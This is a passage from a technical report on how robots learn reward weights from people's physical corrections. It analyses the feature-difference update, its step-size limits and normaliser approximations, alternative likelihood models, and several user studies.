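| 3 | −0.5 | 3, 1.5, 2.25, 1.875 |
| 4 | −1 | 4, 0, 4, 0 |
| 5 | −1.5 | 5, −2.5, 8.75, −8.125 |

At α = 2, one correction is enough. Above 2, the estimate overshoots and the person has to push the arm back up, but the estimate still settles if α is below 4. At 4, the robot alternates forever between two wrong plans, and above 4, each correction makes the next plan worse.

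This agrees with the general result, mentioned by Bottou, that constant learning rates work up to a critical value set by the curvature of the cost. The robot's loss has no curvature for a fixed pair of trajectories, but replanning introduces it. As the plan gets closer to what the person wants, the corrections shrink in proportion, as they would if the robot were descending the curve (θ − 2)²/4. That curve has a curvature of ½, and the critical rate for a quadratic is 2 divided by the curvature, so the critical rate here is 4.

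The value α = 2 looks ideal here only because the person is perfectly consistent. If their placement of the arm instead varied randomly with a standard deviation of 0.4, the estimates with α = 2 would have a standard deviation of 0.8. With α = 0.5, the estimate would eventually vary around the true weight with a standard deviation of about 0.30, and with α = 0.1 this would fall to 0.13. A smaller α therefore gives a steadier estimate but requires more corrections, and the designer usually has to choose α without knowing λ or how noisy the person will be. In one simulation, Losey and colleagues avoided guessing by setting α so that the first update matched the answer from a full Bayesian belief over two possible weights. This was feasible only because the problem was small enough for the full calculation.

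### The limit with several weights

Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *StROL*, work out the same kind of limit for any number of weights. They treat the estimate as the state of a dynamical system and ask when a step brings it closer to θ*. Let e = θ* − θ̂ be the error. For the feature-difference update, the squared length of the error goes down when

α²‖ΔΦ‖² − 2α(e · ΔΦ) < 0,

which for a positive step size means

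α < 2(e · ΔΦ) / ‖ΔΦ‖².

In the scalar example, ΔΦ is e/2 and the limit is again 4. With several weights, a positive step size can work only if e · ΔΦ is positive, which means that the correction points at least roughly from the current weights towards the true ones.

The assumption that ξ_h is better than the plan guarantees this, provided the planner has found the true optimum. The planned trajectory then has the highest reward under θ̂, so θ̂ · ΔΦ is zero or negative. If the correction is an improvement, θ* · ΔΦ is positive. Subtracting θ̂ · ΔΦ from θ* · ΔΦ gives e · ΔΦ > 0. Any correction that improves the trajectory therefore moves the weights closer to θ* if the step is small enough. They may not reach θ*, because a person stops correcting once the path is acceptable and many sets of weights can produce the same path.

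The largest safe step size depends on the person as well as the robot. If the person in the scalar example pushes three times as far as the ideal, the multiplier becomes 1 − 3α/2. A step size of 1.5, which was safe before, now gives a multiplier of −1.25, so the estimates diverge. Mehta and colleagues describe the same behaviour in a robot arm that carries a cup past a pitcher, where a user who overcorrects can leave the arm alternating between avoiding the pitcher and approaching it. To address this, they train a neural network in advance on simulated people to add a correction to each update, so that a wider range of pushes reduces the error.

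### One push, two weights

The two routes from the start of the report show what the update does when features are linked. With weights of 0 on height and −1 on length, the robot takes the high route. The person, whose true weights are −1 on both, pushes the arm down, and the robot infers that they want the low route.

The feature difference is (3, 3) − (6, 2) = (−3, +1). With α = 0.2, the new weights are

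(0, −1) + 0.2 × (−3, +1) = (−0.6, −0.8).

Under these weights, the high route scores −5.2 and the low route −4.2, so the robot switches to the low route after one push from the person.

Both weights changed, but only the change in the height weight was right. As with the detour round the box, the update treated extra length as preferred when the person merely tolerated it, so the robot now penalizes length less than the person would. The rule doesn't distinguish the feature the person had in mind from the others. It changes each weight in proportion to how much its feature changed, here in a ratio of three to one.

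Overall, the weights are still much closer to the true ones, with the distance down from 1 to 0.45. By Mehta and colleagues' condition, any step size α below 0.6 would have brought some improvement. A very small step would have improved the weights without changing the robot's behaviour. Each update raises the score of the preferred route relative to the planned one by α‖ΔΦ‖², here 10α. The preferred low route started one point behind, so the robot would have kept to the high route after a single push with any α below 0.1.

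The same thing happens when a driver steers away from a traffic cone in one of Abi Nader and colleagues' simulated road scenes. The swerve also takes the car out of line with its lane, so ΔΦ has an entry for lane position as well as one for the cone. The robot lowers the weight on keeping to the lane, which reduces its reward for staying there on the next stretch of empty road.

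## What the second-order approximation leaves out

The feature-difference update depends on replacing the normaliser Z(θ) with exp(θ · Φ(ξ_r)). Losey and colleagues present this replacement as the result of a Gaussian integral, as does *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020). *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes it more plainly as replacing the normaliser with the exponentiated cost of the robot's original trajectory. This description is more accurate, because the Gaussian integral contains two further terms that depend on θ. The likelihoods in these papers omit both terms, but both follow from the published observation model.

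### The whole integral

The exponent to integrate is E(ξ) = θ · Φ(ξ) − λ‖ξ − ξ_r‖². At the plan, the effort penalty is zero and has no slope, so the slope g comes from the reward alone. The penalty does curve downwards, by 2λ in every direction. Let C be the total downward curvature of E at ξ_r, which is 2λ plus any downward curvature in the reward. If C is positive in every direction, completing the square gives

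log Z(θ) ≈ θ · Φ(ξ_r) + ½ gᵀC⁻¹g − ½ log |C| + constant.

Someone with weights θ could improve on the plan by moving it by C⁻¹g, to the peak of the bell curve, and the term ½ gᵀC⁻¹g is their net gain after subtracting the effort of pushing. The term is zero only for weights under which the reward has no slope at ξ_r. These include the robot's own estimate θ̂, because the robot chose ξ_r to maximise θ̂ · Φ, and any multiple of θ̂. The term is positive for most other weights, which a posterior has to compare with θ̂.

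The determinant |C| measures how narrow the bell is. It would have no effect on learning if every feature changed linearly as the path moved, because C would then be 2λ in every direction for all weights. But some features, such as distance from a laptop, don't change linearly.

Bobu and colleagues do keep the determinant when they estimate β, which describes how precisely a person corrects the robot. The log-likelihood is −β times the person's wasted effort, plus (k/2) log β, where k is the number of joint torques. The second term comes from the determinant. Without it, the best estimate of β would be zero after any push that wasted any effort, and the robot would treat that person as acting at random.

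In *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, Levine and Koltun (2012) approximated the same kind of integral for complete demonstrations and kept every term. They expanded the reward about the demonstration instead of a plan, so the exponentiated reward at the demonstration appears in both the numerator and the integral and cancels. Their likelihood therefore consists entirely of the gradient and determinant terms that the corrections papers drop. It is higher for rewards under which the demonstration lies close to a sharp peak.

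The second-order approximation requires solving a system of linear equations. The computation grows with the cube of the path length, or linearly if the designer also linearises the robot's dynamics. An optimiser has to solve the system again for many candidate weights, whereas the feature-difference update needs one subtraction.

Levine and Koltun also had to handle weights that put the demonstration in a valley of the reward, where the formula fails. They added a dummy feature with no slope and a constant downward curvature, then gradually reduced its weight to zero. The effort penalty has exactly this form at ξ_r, so it partly protects a model of corrections from the same problem, but not for weights under which the reward curves upwards by more than 2λ in some direction.

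### What the posterior loses

The scalar example provides a check, because its exponent is exactly quadratic and the Gaussian integral is therefore exact. The reward is θh − h²/2, where h is how far the robot lowers its path. With λ = 0.5, the slope at the plan is θ − h_r and C is 2. The discarded term is therefore

(θ − h_r)²/4,

and the determinant is the same for every θ. Restoring the term turns the model into a Gaussian distribution over corrections, with mean (θ + h_r)/2 and variance ½. For θ = 2, that mean is the halfway point that the ideal person chose, as it should be.

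Suppose the robot plans h_r = 0 and the person lowers the path to 1. Under the full model, a person with θ = 2 would make this correction on average, while a person with θ = 10 would lower the path to 5. The correction is about 9 million times more probable for θ = 2 than for θ = 10. The simplified likelihood is proportional to exp(θ), so it favors θ = 10 by a factor of about 3,000. It accounts for how much a person with θ = 10 would gain from the correction, but not for how much more they could have gained by pushing further.

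After one ideal correction, the simplified log-likelihood is θ plus a constant, which has no maximum, so the simplified posterior needs its prior. The full model recovers θ = 2 even with a flat prior, because its log-likelihood, θ − θ²/4 plus a constant, peaks there. The robot can also limit the weights by projecting them back onto a ball of radius 1 after an update. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification* reports that this helped keep changes in the cost function smooth.

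With the prior variance α = 0.5 and a starting estimate of 0, the estimates after each ideal correction are as follows.

| Method | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full posterior | 0.4 | 0.667 | 0.857 | 1.0 |
| Feature-difference update | 0.5 | 0.875 | 1.156 | 1.367 |
| Feature-difference update, never replanning | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

The simplified rule gets closer to the true weight here. Under the prior, θ is probably within about 0.7 of zero, so a weight of 2 is nearly three standard deviations away. The full posterior is held back by this prior and needs 76 ideal corrections to get within 5% of the true weight, compared with 11 for the simplified rule. A designer who sets α too low will therefore benefit from the omission. With α = 5, the full posterior does better, giving estimates of 1.43, 1.67, 1.76 and 1.82, while those of the simplified rule diverge.

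In the last row of the table, the robot never replans, so the person makes the same correction every time and ΔΦ stays at 1. The estimate rises by 0.5 with each correction, reaches the correct value at the fourth, and keeps rising without limit, because nothing in the simplified rule's likelihood stops it. Replanning normally prevents this by making each correction smaller than the last.

The robot has to replan often enough. A robot that counted a half-second push as 50 corrections but replanned only afterwards would end up with a weight of 25. Losey and colleagues' algorithm avoids this by replanning at every timestep.

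### The update as a gradient step

The rule has a better justification as one step uphill on the log-likelihood, starting from θ̂. Differentiating log Z with respect to the weights gives the average feature totals under the model, so the exact gradient is

Φ(ξ_h) − E[Φ(ξ) | ξ_r, θ],

where E[·] now denotes an average over all the trajectories that a person with weights θ might prefer, each weighted by its probability. The feature-difference update uses Φ(ξ_r) in place of this average.

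At θ = θ̂, substituting the plan's features Φ(ξ_r) for the model's average features is usually reasonable. The plan has the highest reward under θ̂ and requires no effort, so it is the model's most probable trajectory. If the other probable trajectories are close to the plan and spread roughly evenly around it, their average features will be close to Φ(ξ_r). In the scalar example the two are equal, so the feature-difference update is an exact gradient step.

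The approximation is exact only at the starting point. After the first correction, the gradient is 1 − θ/2, which is 1 at θ = 0 and 0.75 at θ = 0.5. The simplified rule multiplies the initial gradient by α = 0.5 and moves to θ = 0.5. The full posterior peaks at θ = 0.4, where α times the gradient equals the distance from the starting point. The two answers converge as α gets smaller.

When features curve, the substitution has an error even at θ̂. For feature k, the second-order expansion puts it at

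½ tr(C⁻¹∇²Φ_k),

where ∇²Φ_k is the curvature of that feature's total and tr adds up the diagonal entries of the product. If the distribution of trajectories is lopsided, there is another error of similar size, which a second-order expansion can't show. Both shrink as C grows, which happens when people are more precise or more reluctant to move the arm.

Suppose the robot in the scalar example also has to learn the weight on h². The average of h² under the model is h_r² + ½, because the average of a square exceeds the square of the average by the variance. If the person leaves the path unchanged, ΔΦ is zero and the simplified rule changes nothing. The exact gradient for the weight on h² is −½, so the robot would lower that weight and make the peak of the reward sharper. This makes sense because someone who leaves a path alone when they could have moved it either way probably has a fairly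 strong preference for it.

The argument also requires ξ_r to be an interior optimum, meaning that the path can move in any direction and the reward has zero slope there. A plan held at a limit breaks this condition. If the table stops the robot from lowering its path by more than 1, a robot that has correctly learned θ = 2 has to plan h_r = 1, even though a lower path would earn more reward. Corrections can then only raise the path. Under the model, the corrected paths of a person with exactly these weights average h = 0.58, so the exact gradient averages zero, but the simplified rule uses a ΔΦ that averages −0.42. With α = 0.5, the rule lowers a correct weight by an average of 0.21 per correction.

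A different problem arises when an obstacle has a good route on each side. Even when the reward is flat at the planned route, the other route can be almost as good. The model's average trajectory then lies between the two, unless the effort penalty makes the far route very unlikely, and no expansion about a single path can capture this.

### Computing the average instead

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the source of the noisily rational model, uses the exact gradient. It changes the weights until the average features under the model match the features of the demonstrations. Levine and Koltun explain that this requires heavy computation because computing the normaliser requires a complete policy for the current reward, and the work grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

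The calculation is feasible online if the problem is small. *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues, 2021) studied a robot that watches a pedestrian and learns how they balance reaching a goal against avoiding obstacles. The robot compares the value of the pedestrian's action with the average value of the actions they could have taken. This average covers only the possible headings at one moment, whereas a correction to a seven-jointed arm involves whole trajectories.

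Even with the average included, the starting weights mattered. If the robot began with a weight of 0.9 on avoiding obstacles, it needed about 4.7 seconds in the best case to learn that the pedestrian mainly wanted to reach the goal. If it began at 0.25, it could learn any other value in under 2.2 seconds. Obstacles blocked the direct path, so the pedestrian had to walk around them regardless of preference.

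Hoegerman and Losey (2023), in *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, compared several ways to treat the normaliser and proved that a robot can ignore it when it is the same for all weights. For linear rewards with weights of fixed length, they say this holds when the possible feature totals form a sphere centred on zero. (The trajectories would also have to be spread evenly over the sphere, because the integral counts trajectories.) Features between 0 and 1 cannot form such a sphere, because they are never negative.

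In their working example, a robot has to decide whether a person wants a cup horizontal or vertical, and considers both equally likely. The reward is −5(s + 1) if the person wants it horizontal and −(π/2 − s) if they want it vertical, where s is the cup's angle from horizontal in radians. The robot planned to hold the cup vertically, and the person turns it to horizontal. With no effort penalty and β = 1, the odds are as follows. The last row uses the published approximation.

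| Normaliser | Odds in favour of horizontal |
|---|---|
| Ignored | 1 to 31 |
| Best reward possible under each preference | 4.8 to 1 |
| Exact integral | 19 to 1 |
| Reward of the robot's plan under each preference | about 12,400 to 1 |

Without a normaliser, the robot draws the wrong conclusion, because the first reward is more negative at every angle. The published approximation reaches the right conclusion but is far too confident. If the robot had already planned to hold the cup horizontally and the person had left it there, the approximation would give even odds, although the exact answer would still be 19 to 1. This example is hard for the approximation because each plan lies at an end of the cup's range, so neither is an interior optimum.

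The second row uses a more demanding form of Laplace's method than the feature-difference update. Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021) use this form in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*. For each candidate θ, they search for the best corrections the person could have made and use the score of those corrections as the normaliser. When the exponent is quadratic, the best score exceeds the plan's score by exactly ½ gᵀC⁻¹g, so this method keeps the slope term and omits only the determinant. In the scalar example, it would reproduce the full posterior. The search is too slow to run while someone is pushing the robot, so Li and colleagues run it beforehand for a sample of weights and store the results.

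Hoegerman and Losey's own method, Double Metropolis–Hastings, avoids calculating the normaliser. It explores possible weights at random and, for each proposed θ′, generates an imaginary trajectory ξ′ that a person with those weights might give. With one human trajectory and a linear reward, the choice between the current θ and the proposed θ′ depends, apart from the prior, on

β(θ′ − θ) · (Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ′)).

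This is again a difference in feature totals, but it uses a newly sampled trajectory instead of the robot's plan. Over many draws, these samples represent the whole distribution, which the simplified rule reduces to one path.

In three simulated tasks, each with 100 simulated people who gave three demonstrations, ignoring the normaliser produced the largest errors in the weights and Double Metropolis–Hastings the smallest. Ten people then corrected a real robot arm in three tasks. When the methods accounted for each correction's dependence on the previous one, Double Metropolis–Hastings had lower error than ignoring the normaliser, sampling it or using the best possible reward. It also had lower regret, which is the reward lost by following the learned path instead of the ideal one. These results support accounting for the normaliser, but they don't show how much accuracy the feature-difference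 update loses, because none of the methods used the robot's plan as the reference.

### Constant gain and falling gain

In the scalar example, the full posterior can also be written as a feature-difference update, but its gain (the multiplier on ΔΦ) falls with each correction because each one adds ½ to the precision (inverse variance) of the estimate. The gain is 0.4, 0.333, 0.286 and 0.25 for the first four corrections, while the simplified rule's gain stays at 0.5.

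The simplified rule's constant gain matters once people are as noisy as the model assumes. The latest correction always moves the estimate by the same fraction of ΔΦ, so the noise never averages out. Suppose that people's true weights follow the prior and their corrections vary with a variance of ½. The simplified rule's mean squared error falls from 0.5 towards a limit of 2/7, or about 0.29. The full posterior's error reaches 2/7 after three corrections and 1/12 after twenty.

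The simplified rule's constant gain is an advantage when preferences change. Suppose someone with a weight of 2 gives twenty ideal corrections, and then a person with a weight of 0 takes over. The simplified rule's estimate has reached 1.99, and three corrections from the second person halve it. The full posterior's estimate has reached only 1.67, but halving it takes 24 corrections because the posterior treats all corrections as evidence about a single unchanging weight.

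Restoring the missing term doesn't make the gain fall if the prior is reset at each correction. Bobu and colleagues centre a new prior on the current estimate each time and give it the same variance α. This changes nothing under the simplified likelihood, but under the full one it discards the precision gained so far. In the scalar example the gain would then stay at 0.4, and the estimates would be 0.4, 0.72, 0.976 and 1.181. This would still be safer than the simplified rule. Each ideal correction would multiply the error by 2/(2 + α), which is between 0 and 1 for any positive α, so the estimate would never overshoot or diverge, even with a large α. A designer who expects preferences to change slowly can use a Kalman filter to choose a gain between the constant one and the falling one, as Losey and O'Malley (2018) did in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*.

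## Experiments on learning during the task

The worked examples so far each isolate one approximation. To measure the combined effect of the approximations, Losey and colleagues simulated the whole loop alongside a robot that kept a full belief over the weights. The main evidence from people is a ten-person study that Bajcsy and colleagues published in 2017 and the journal paper reports again.

### The update against a full belief

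The simulated robot is a point that carries a cup across a plane from a fixed start to a fixed goal. With its initial weights, the reward depends only on path length, so the robot plans a straight line. The simulated person wants the cup nearer the table, which corresponds to a weight of 1 on the table feature. Whenever the robot strays too far from the person's ideal path, the person guides it back.

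Losey and colleagues ran this task with three robots. One used impedance control and learned nothing, and another used the feature-difference update. The third used the QMDP approximation with a belief over two possible weights, 0 and 1, and its initial belief gave the correct weight a probability of 0.1. With continuous weights and more dimensions, the QMDP solution would have required too much computation.

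The QMDP robot learned fastest and had the lowest regret, because the person corrected it at one fewer timestep. Both learning robots did much better than impedance control. However, the simulated person steered towards a fixed path instead of choosing pushes by their value, so they did not follow the noisily rational model. With a person who did follow the model, normalised regret was 0.55 for QMDP and 0.62 for the feature-difference update.

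The update's regret was about 13% higher. Losey and colleagues call this difference negligible compared with the gap to impedance control. If the normalisation gives the impedance robot a regret of 1, that gap is 0.38, and the difference of 0.07 is nearly a fifth of it, which is small but not quite negligible.

The comparison also depends on the step size, which Losey and colleagues chose so that the two learning robots would agree after the first correction:

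α = (b¹ − θ̂⁰) / ΔΦ⁰,

where b¹ is the QMDP robot's probability, after one correction from a person who follows the model, that the weight is 1, and ΔΦ⁰ is the feature difference from that correction. This prevents a badly chosen α from distorting the comparison, but it also gives the update a step size that came from the solution it was competing against.

The two methods diverge after the first correction. In the earlier example, two pushes raised a belief from 0.1 to 0.36 and then to 0.74, and a third would raise it to 0.93. A weight that also starts at 0.1 is set up to match the belief after the first push. If the feature difference does not grow, each later update adds at most 0.26, so the weight reaches no more than 0.61 after the second push and 0.87 after the third. The belief rises faster because Bayes' rule multiplies the odds, while the update adds to the weight.

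The simulation is a limited test of the approximations because the weight has only two possible values. The QMDP robot considers only 0 and 1, so it can't overshoot, whereas the update estimates the weight on a continuous scale. The belief is also a single number, equal to the average weight, so replacing it with a single estimate loses little information. In real tasks with several uncertain weights, a single estimate could represent the belief badly, for example when a push might be meant to correct either height or tilt. QMDP is itself an approximation, so the simulation does not measure the loss relative to an exact POMDP solution.

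### Learning against bending the path

A robot can also respond to a push by adopting the deformed path ξ_h as its new plan, without learning any weights. Losey and colleagues compared this with the feature-difference update in a task where the person wanted the cup kept away from a laptop. Both robots computed the deformed path with the same formula and differed only in whether they adopted it as the plan or used it to update the weights.

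The deforming robot's path accumulated local bends, and the robot still needed corrections further along. The learning robot gave more weight to avoiding the laptop and replanned the whole path. After four corrections, it followed the person's preferred route unaided.

The preprint is inconsistent about effort. In one sentence, the person "expends more effort with Learning", but according to the caption of the figure it summarises, the deforming robot required more effort and more corrections, and the paragraph's conclusion is also that learning requires less effort. The sentence is almost certainly a mistake, since each deformation fixes only part of the path and the person must correct the rest.

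Losey and O'Malley had already found a similar pattern in their 2019 paper, on a simulated two-jointed arm making a stirring motion. The person had to keep correcting an arm that only deformed its path, while a robot that learned an objective and replanned soon followed the correct motion. Their method, which adjusts the trajectory's parameters directly, had a similar error to replanning but took 0.022 milliseconds per update instead of 86.3. At 86.3 milliseconds, a robot can replan about 12 times a second, which may be enough for a task with two or three features. For more complex tasks, Losey and O'Malley expected replanning to take more than a second, which would be too slow for a robot to respond smoothly to a push.

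### The 2017 user study

Bajcsy and colleagues recruited ten people, five men and five women aged 18 to 34, from the University of California, Berkeley community. All had technical backgrounds, and none had used the robot before. The robot was a JACO2, a seven-jointed arm made by Kinova.

In a within-subjects design, each participant worked with two versions of the robot. One learned from pushes and replanned, while the other used the same impedance controller but never changed its weights. The researchers balanced the order across participants so that practice would not consistently favour one version.

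After a familiarisation task, participants corrected the arm in three cup-carrying tasks. In one, the robot tilted the cup and participants had to keep it upright. In another, it carried the cup too high above the table. In the last, its path crossed a laptop. Participants attempted each task twice with each version. The planned motion lasted 15 seconds.

Before each task, the researchers showed participants the robot's original path and the desired one, and asked them to achieve the desired behaviour with as little intervention as possible. Effort was the total size of the joint torques from participants' pushes, and interaction time was how long they pushed. Task cost was the difference between the actual and ideal values of the feature that needed changing.

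Learning reduced effort (F = 86.29), interaction time (F = 75.52) and task cost (F = 21.85), each with 1 and 116 degrees of freedom and p < 0.0001. An F statistic compares the variation between conditions with the unexplained variation, and is around 1 when the condition makes no difference. These values imply that, after setting aside variance due to the other factors in the analysis, learning explains about 43% of the variance in effort, 39% in interaction time and 16% in task cost.

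The smaller effect on cost makes sense because people can compensate for a robot that doesn't learn. If they keep pushing, they can hold the arm close to the right path, so part of the robot's error is measured as human effort instead of cost.

The degrees of freedom in these tests suggest that the analysis had no term for the participant. Ten people, three tasks, two attempts and two versions of the robot make 120 trials, and subtracting one for each of the four combinations of version and attempt leaves 116. Without a participant term, the analysis would have treated repeated trials by one person as separate evidence, although one person's trials tend to be alike. The effects on effort and time are large enough that a stricter analysis would probably still find them, but the strength of the evidence on cost is less certain.

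The survey used a seven-point scale. For the first three measures in the table, Bajcsy and colleagues combined several questions into one score, where higher numbers are more favourable to the robot. The last row comes from a single question.

| Survey measure | Impedance | Learning | F(1,9) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot understood the person's wishes | 1.70 | 5.10 | 118.56 | < 0.0001 |
| Robot needed little correction | 1.25 | 5.10 | 85.25 | < 0.0001 |
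| Robot collaborated | 1.80 | 4.80 | 55.86 | < 0.0001 |
| Easy to anticipate the robot's response | 4.90 | 4.70 | 0.06 | 0.82 |

Learning did not make the robot easier to predict, and a separate question about whether its responses were surprising also showed no significant difference (p = 0.37). An impedance-controlled arm always returns to the same path, so it is easy to predict even when that path is wrong. One participant said that after a hard enough push the learning robot sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode" and then behave correctly. A planner that chooses between separate routes could give this impression, because small changes in the weights have no visible effect until another route scores higher.

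Participants did no better on their second attempt with the learning robot, but improved marginally with the impedance robot. Bajcsy and colleagues suggest that impedance control may be easier to get used to, but the evidence for this is weak because the effect of practice was not significant with either robot.

### What the comparison can support

The study shows that people with no experience of this arm could change its behaviour during a task by pushing it, and that this saved them work. We cannot tell from its design how well the update would handle preferences that are less clear or have more parts.

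Assigning the objective gave every participant the same ideal path, so the researchers could calculate the cost. But participants had just watched the path they were supposed to teach. Someone at home may know only that the arm feels too close, or may change their mind as it moves. The study did not test whether the robot could learn such a vague or changing preference.

Each task also had only two features, path length and the one that needed changing, and the robot knew both. The weight on path length was fixed, so the robot had only one weight to learn. Any push that brought the cup closer to upright would therefore move that weight in the right direction. Even a rule that used only the sign of ΔΦ would probably have beaten a robot that learned nothing. The study therefore provides little evidence for this particular formula, and it could not test whether a push would also change the wrong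 weight. The same research group examined that problem in a later 12-person study with more features.

The choice of baseline also matters, because an impedance controller makes people work against its spring for much of the task. In Losey and O'Malley's wrist-robot study, participants rated the controller that yielded without learning almost as easy to correct as the learning method (4.9 against 5.1 on a seven-point scale, p = 0.743). Some of the large difference in perceived effort in 2017 may therefore reflect the impedance controller's resistance. Learning still reduced interaction time on the wrist robot when the path was wrong, so yielding did not provide all the benefit.

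That study also found that learning could make a robot easier to predict, with a score of 5.8 compared with 4.0 for the yielding controller. But its method did not learn reward weights, and participants could see the robot's current state on the screen, so the result doesn't show whether the feature-difference update would have been more predictable with a better display.

The cost measure leaves out path length, even though it was part of the robot's objective. If a participant kept the cup upright by pushing the arm along an unnecessarily long route, the detour would not affect the score. Measuring one feature makes it easier to see whether the robot corrected the intended problem, but it cannot show whether the whole motion improved under the full objective.

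### Later studies and the missing replication

No independent group appears to have repeated the 2017 comparison with a larger or less technical sample. Several later studies involve physical corrections but address different questions.

Mehta and colleagues, including Bajcsy and Losey, ran an in-person study on a seven-jointed Franka arm, with the robot starting each trial from random weights. They compared their method with two earlier online approaches. Some participants using the earlier approaches gave up after a few corrections, and those trials had short correction times but high regret. A short interaction time alone therefore doesn't show that the robot learned efficiently. In the 2017 study, task cost fell along with interaction time, so participants giving up is unlikely to explain its main result.

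In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), 15 people from a campus community taught a Franka arm through two demonstrations, two corrections and two preference choices. The baselines were imitation-learning methods, so the results provide little evidence about the feature-difference update. *Learning from Human Directional Corrections* (2020), from a different group, tested whether people can teach through directional commands, using keyboard corrections in simulated games with a robot arm and a quadrotor. This setup avoids the difficulty of physically pushing an arm with many joints.

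The robots in larger studies only appeared to learn. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), 60 people from a university community corrected an arm that followed preset waypoints. The arm in the data from Wang and colleagues also followed preset waypoints. Such data can show how people correct a robot, but not whether updating its weights would have made the next correction unnecessary.

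Wang and Fitzgerald independently tested one part of the method, the comparison of whole paths, on 876 of those corrections. They trained models to assign a higher value to the corrected path than to the plan it replaced, then used the models to infer where the person wanted the block to go. Their error measure is zero when the inferred distribution of goals matches the target exactly. With a linear value function, comparing whole paths gave an error of 1.70, and comparing the paths at 30 matched points gave 1.57. With a neural network, the errors fell to 0.70 and 0.07, respectively.

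Averaging over the whole path apparently discarded information that the point-by-point comparison kept, especially when the model could represent nonlinear preferences. The feature-difference update also compares totals over whole paths and uses a linear reward, so it may lose such information too. However, Wang and Fitzgerald inferred goals instead of reward weights and trained their models offline, on features such as progress and alignment with a possible goal. They leave it to future work to test whether the learned values would reduce the need for corrections during physical interaction.

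## Other probability models for the same comparison

The feature-difference update depends on one assumption about how people choose corrections. Other assumptions lead to different update rules for the same pair of trajectories. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes many kinds of human feedback as a choice from a set of options, where people tend to pick options with more reward. It treats a push as a choice among all the deformations the person could have caused. When someone supplies an improved trajectory, the set can be reduced to that trajectory and the robot's plan.

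### A choice between two trajectories

With only ξ_h and ξ_r to choose from, the probability of the person's choice follows the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons from 1952:

P(ξ_h preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ · ΔΦ)).

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of choosing ξ_h over ξ_r are exp(θ · ΔΦ). The feature-difference update uses this same expression as its likelihood, apart from the effort penalty. The update therefore maximises the odds of the correction, which have no upper bound, whereas fitting a Bradley–Terry model maximises the correction's probability, which cannot exceed 1.

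The gradient of the log-probability is

σ(−θ · ΔΦ)ΔΦ, where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

With a logistic model, the update points in the same direction as the feature-difference update but is multiplied by the probability that the model had given to the opposite choice. This probability is 0.88 when θ · ΔΦ is −2, 0.5 when it is 0, and 0.12 when it is 2, so the weights change most after choices the model had rated unlikely.

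With the same α, the first logistic step after a correction arrives is between half and all of the feature-difference step. The plan has the highest reward under θ̂, so θ̂ · ΔΦ cannot be positive and the factor is at least 0.5. In the two-route example, ΔΦ is (−3, +1) and the starting weights are (0, −1), so θ̂ · ΔΦ is −1 and the factor is 0.73. Either rule switches the robot to the low route after one push.

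The rules diverge when the robot reuses an old comparison. A robot might store corrections and replay them several times so that later updates don't undo what it learned earlier. The table shows the weights after one and ten uses of the same push, with α = 0.2 and true weights of (−1, −1).

| Uses of the push | Feature-difference weights | θ̂ · ΔΦ | Logistic weights | θ̂ · ΔΦ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
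| 1 | (−0.6, −0.8) | 1 | (−0.44, −0.85) | 0.46 |
| 10 | (−6, +1) | 19 | (−1.19, −0.60) | 2.96 |

After ten uses of the comparison, the feature-difference rule has made the weight on path length positive, so the learned reward now favors longer paths. The logistic rule has almost stopped changing its weights, because they already give the push a high probability. It never stops completely, since larger weights always fit a single comparison slightly better, but even after a thousand uses θ̂ · ΔΦ would be only about 7.6.

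Bradley–Terry can also reach a finite weight from conflicting corrections without a prior. Suppose three corrections raise a feature by one unit and a fourth lowers it by one unit. With the feature-difference update, each pass through the four adds 2α to the weight, however large it already is. With Bradley–Terry, the weight settles at 1.10, where the model assigns a probability of three-quarters to raising the feature.

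The logistic rule helps less during a task, because a robot that replans after every push rarely encounters an old comparison. In the scalar example, where the robot learns how far to lower its path, the factor approaches 0.5 as the estimate approaches the true weight, so the rule behaves there like the feature-difference update with half the step size. This doubles the largest stable α from 4 to 8, but a large enough α still makes the robot overshoot forever.

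### Corrections and questions

Bradley–Terry does not account for the fact that, in a correction, the person came up with the alternative. In the scalar example, a person lowers the path from 0 to 1, which gains 1.5 units of reward if θ = 2 and 9.5 if θ = 10. Bradley–Terry therefore gives the choice a probability of 0.82 if θ = 2 and almost 1 if θ = 10. This slightly favours θ = 10, whereas the full model strongly favoured θ = 2. The results differ because a yes-or-no preference between 0 and 1 contains no evidence of where the person would have stopped.

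For a linear reward, a noiseless answer to a comparison splits the space of possible weights in two and rules out one side. Jeon and colleagues illustrate the difference between comparisons and corrections with a robot that must reach a goal near a rug. When a person chooses between a path over the rug and one around it, the robot can rule out rewards that favour the rug. When a person corrects the path, the robot can also rule out rewards that favour a dirty rug, because the person could have chosen a path that grazed it but didn't. The robot learns nothing about the goal from either kind of feedback, because all the available paths end there. Jeon and colleagues warn that nobody observes the set of options behind a correction. If the designer assumes options that the person never considered, the robot may learn the wrong reward.

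A person can only correct what the robot does. If the plan never passes near a laptop, no push will show how much the person minds the robot carrying coffee over it. By asking questions, the robot can choose what to learn. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) had a robot show people pairs of trajectories and ask which they preferred. Each answer provides at most one bit of information, so the choice of question matters a lot.

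Their robot picks the pair with the greatest expected information gain. This is the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's average uncertainty under the robot's current distribution of weights. Suppose that two sets of weights are equally likely, and that a person would choose the left trajectory 90% of the time with one set and 10% of the time with the other. The robot's uncertainty is 1 bit and the person's is 0.47 bits, so the expected gain is 0.53 bits. Two identical trajectories provide no information, because the person would be as unsure as the robot.

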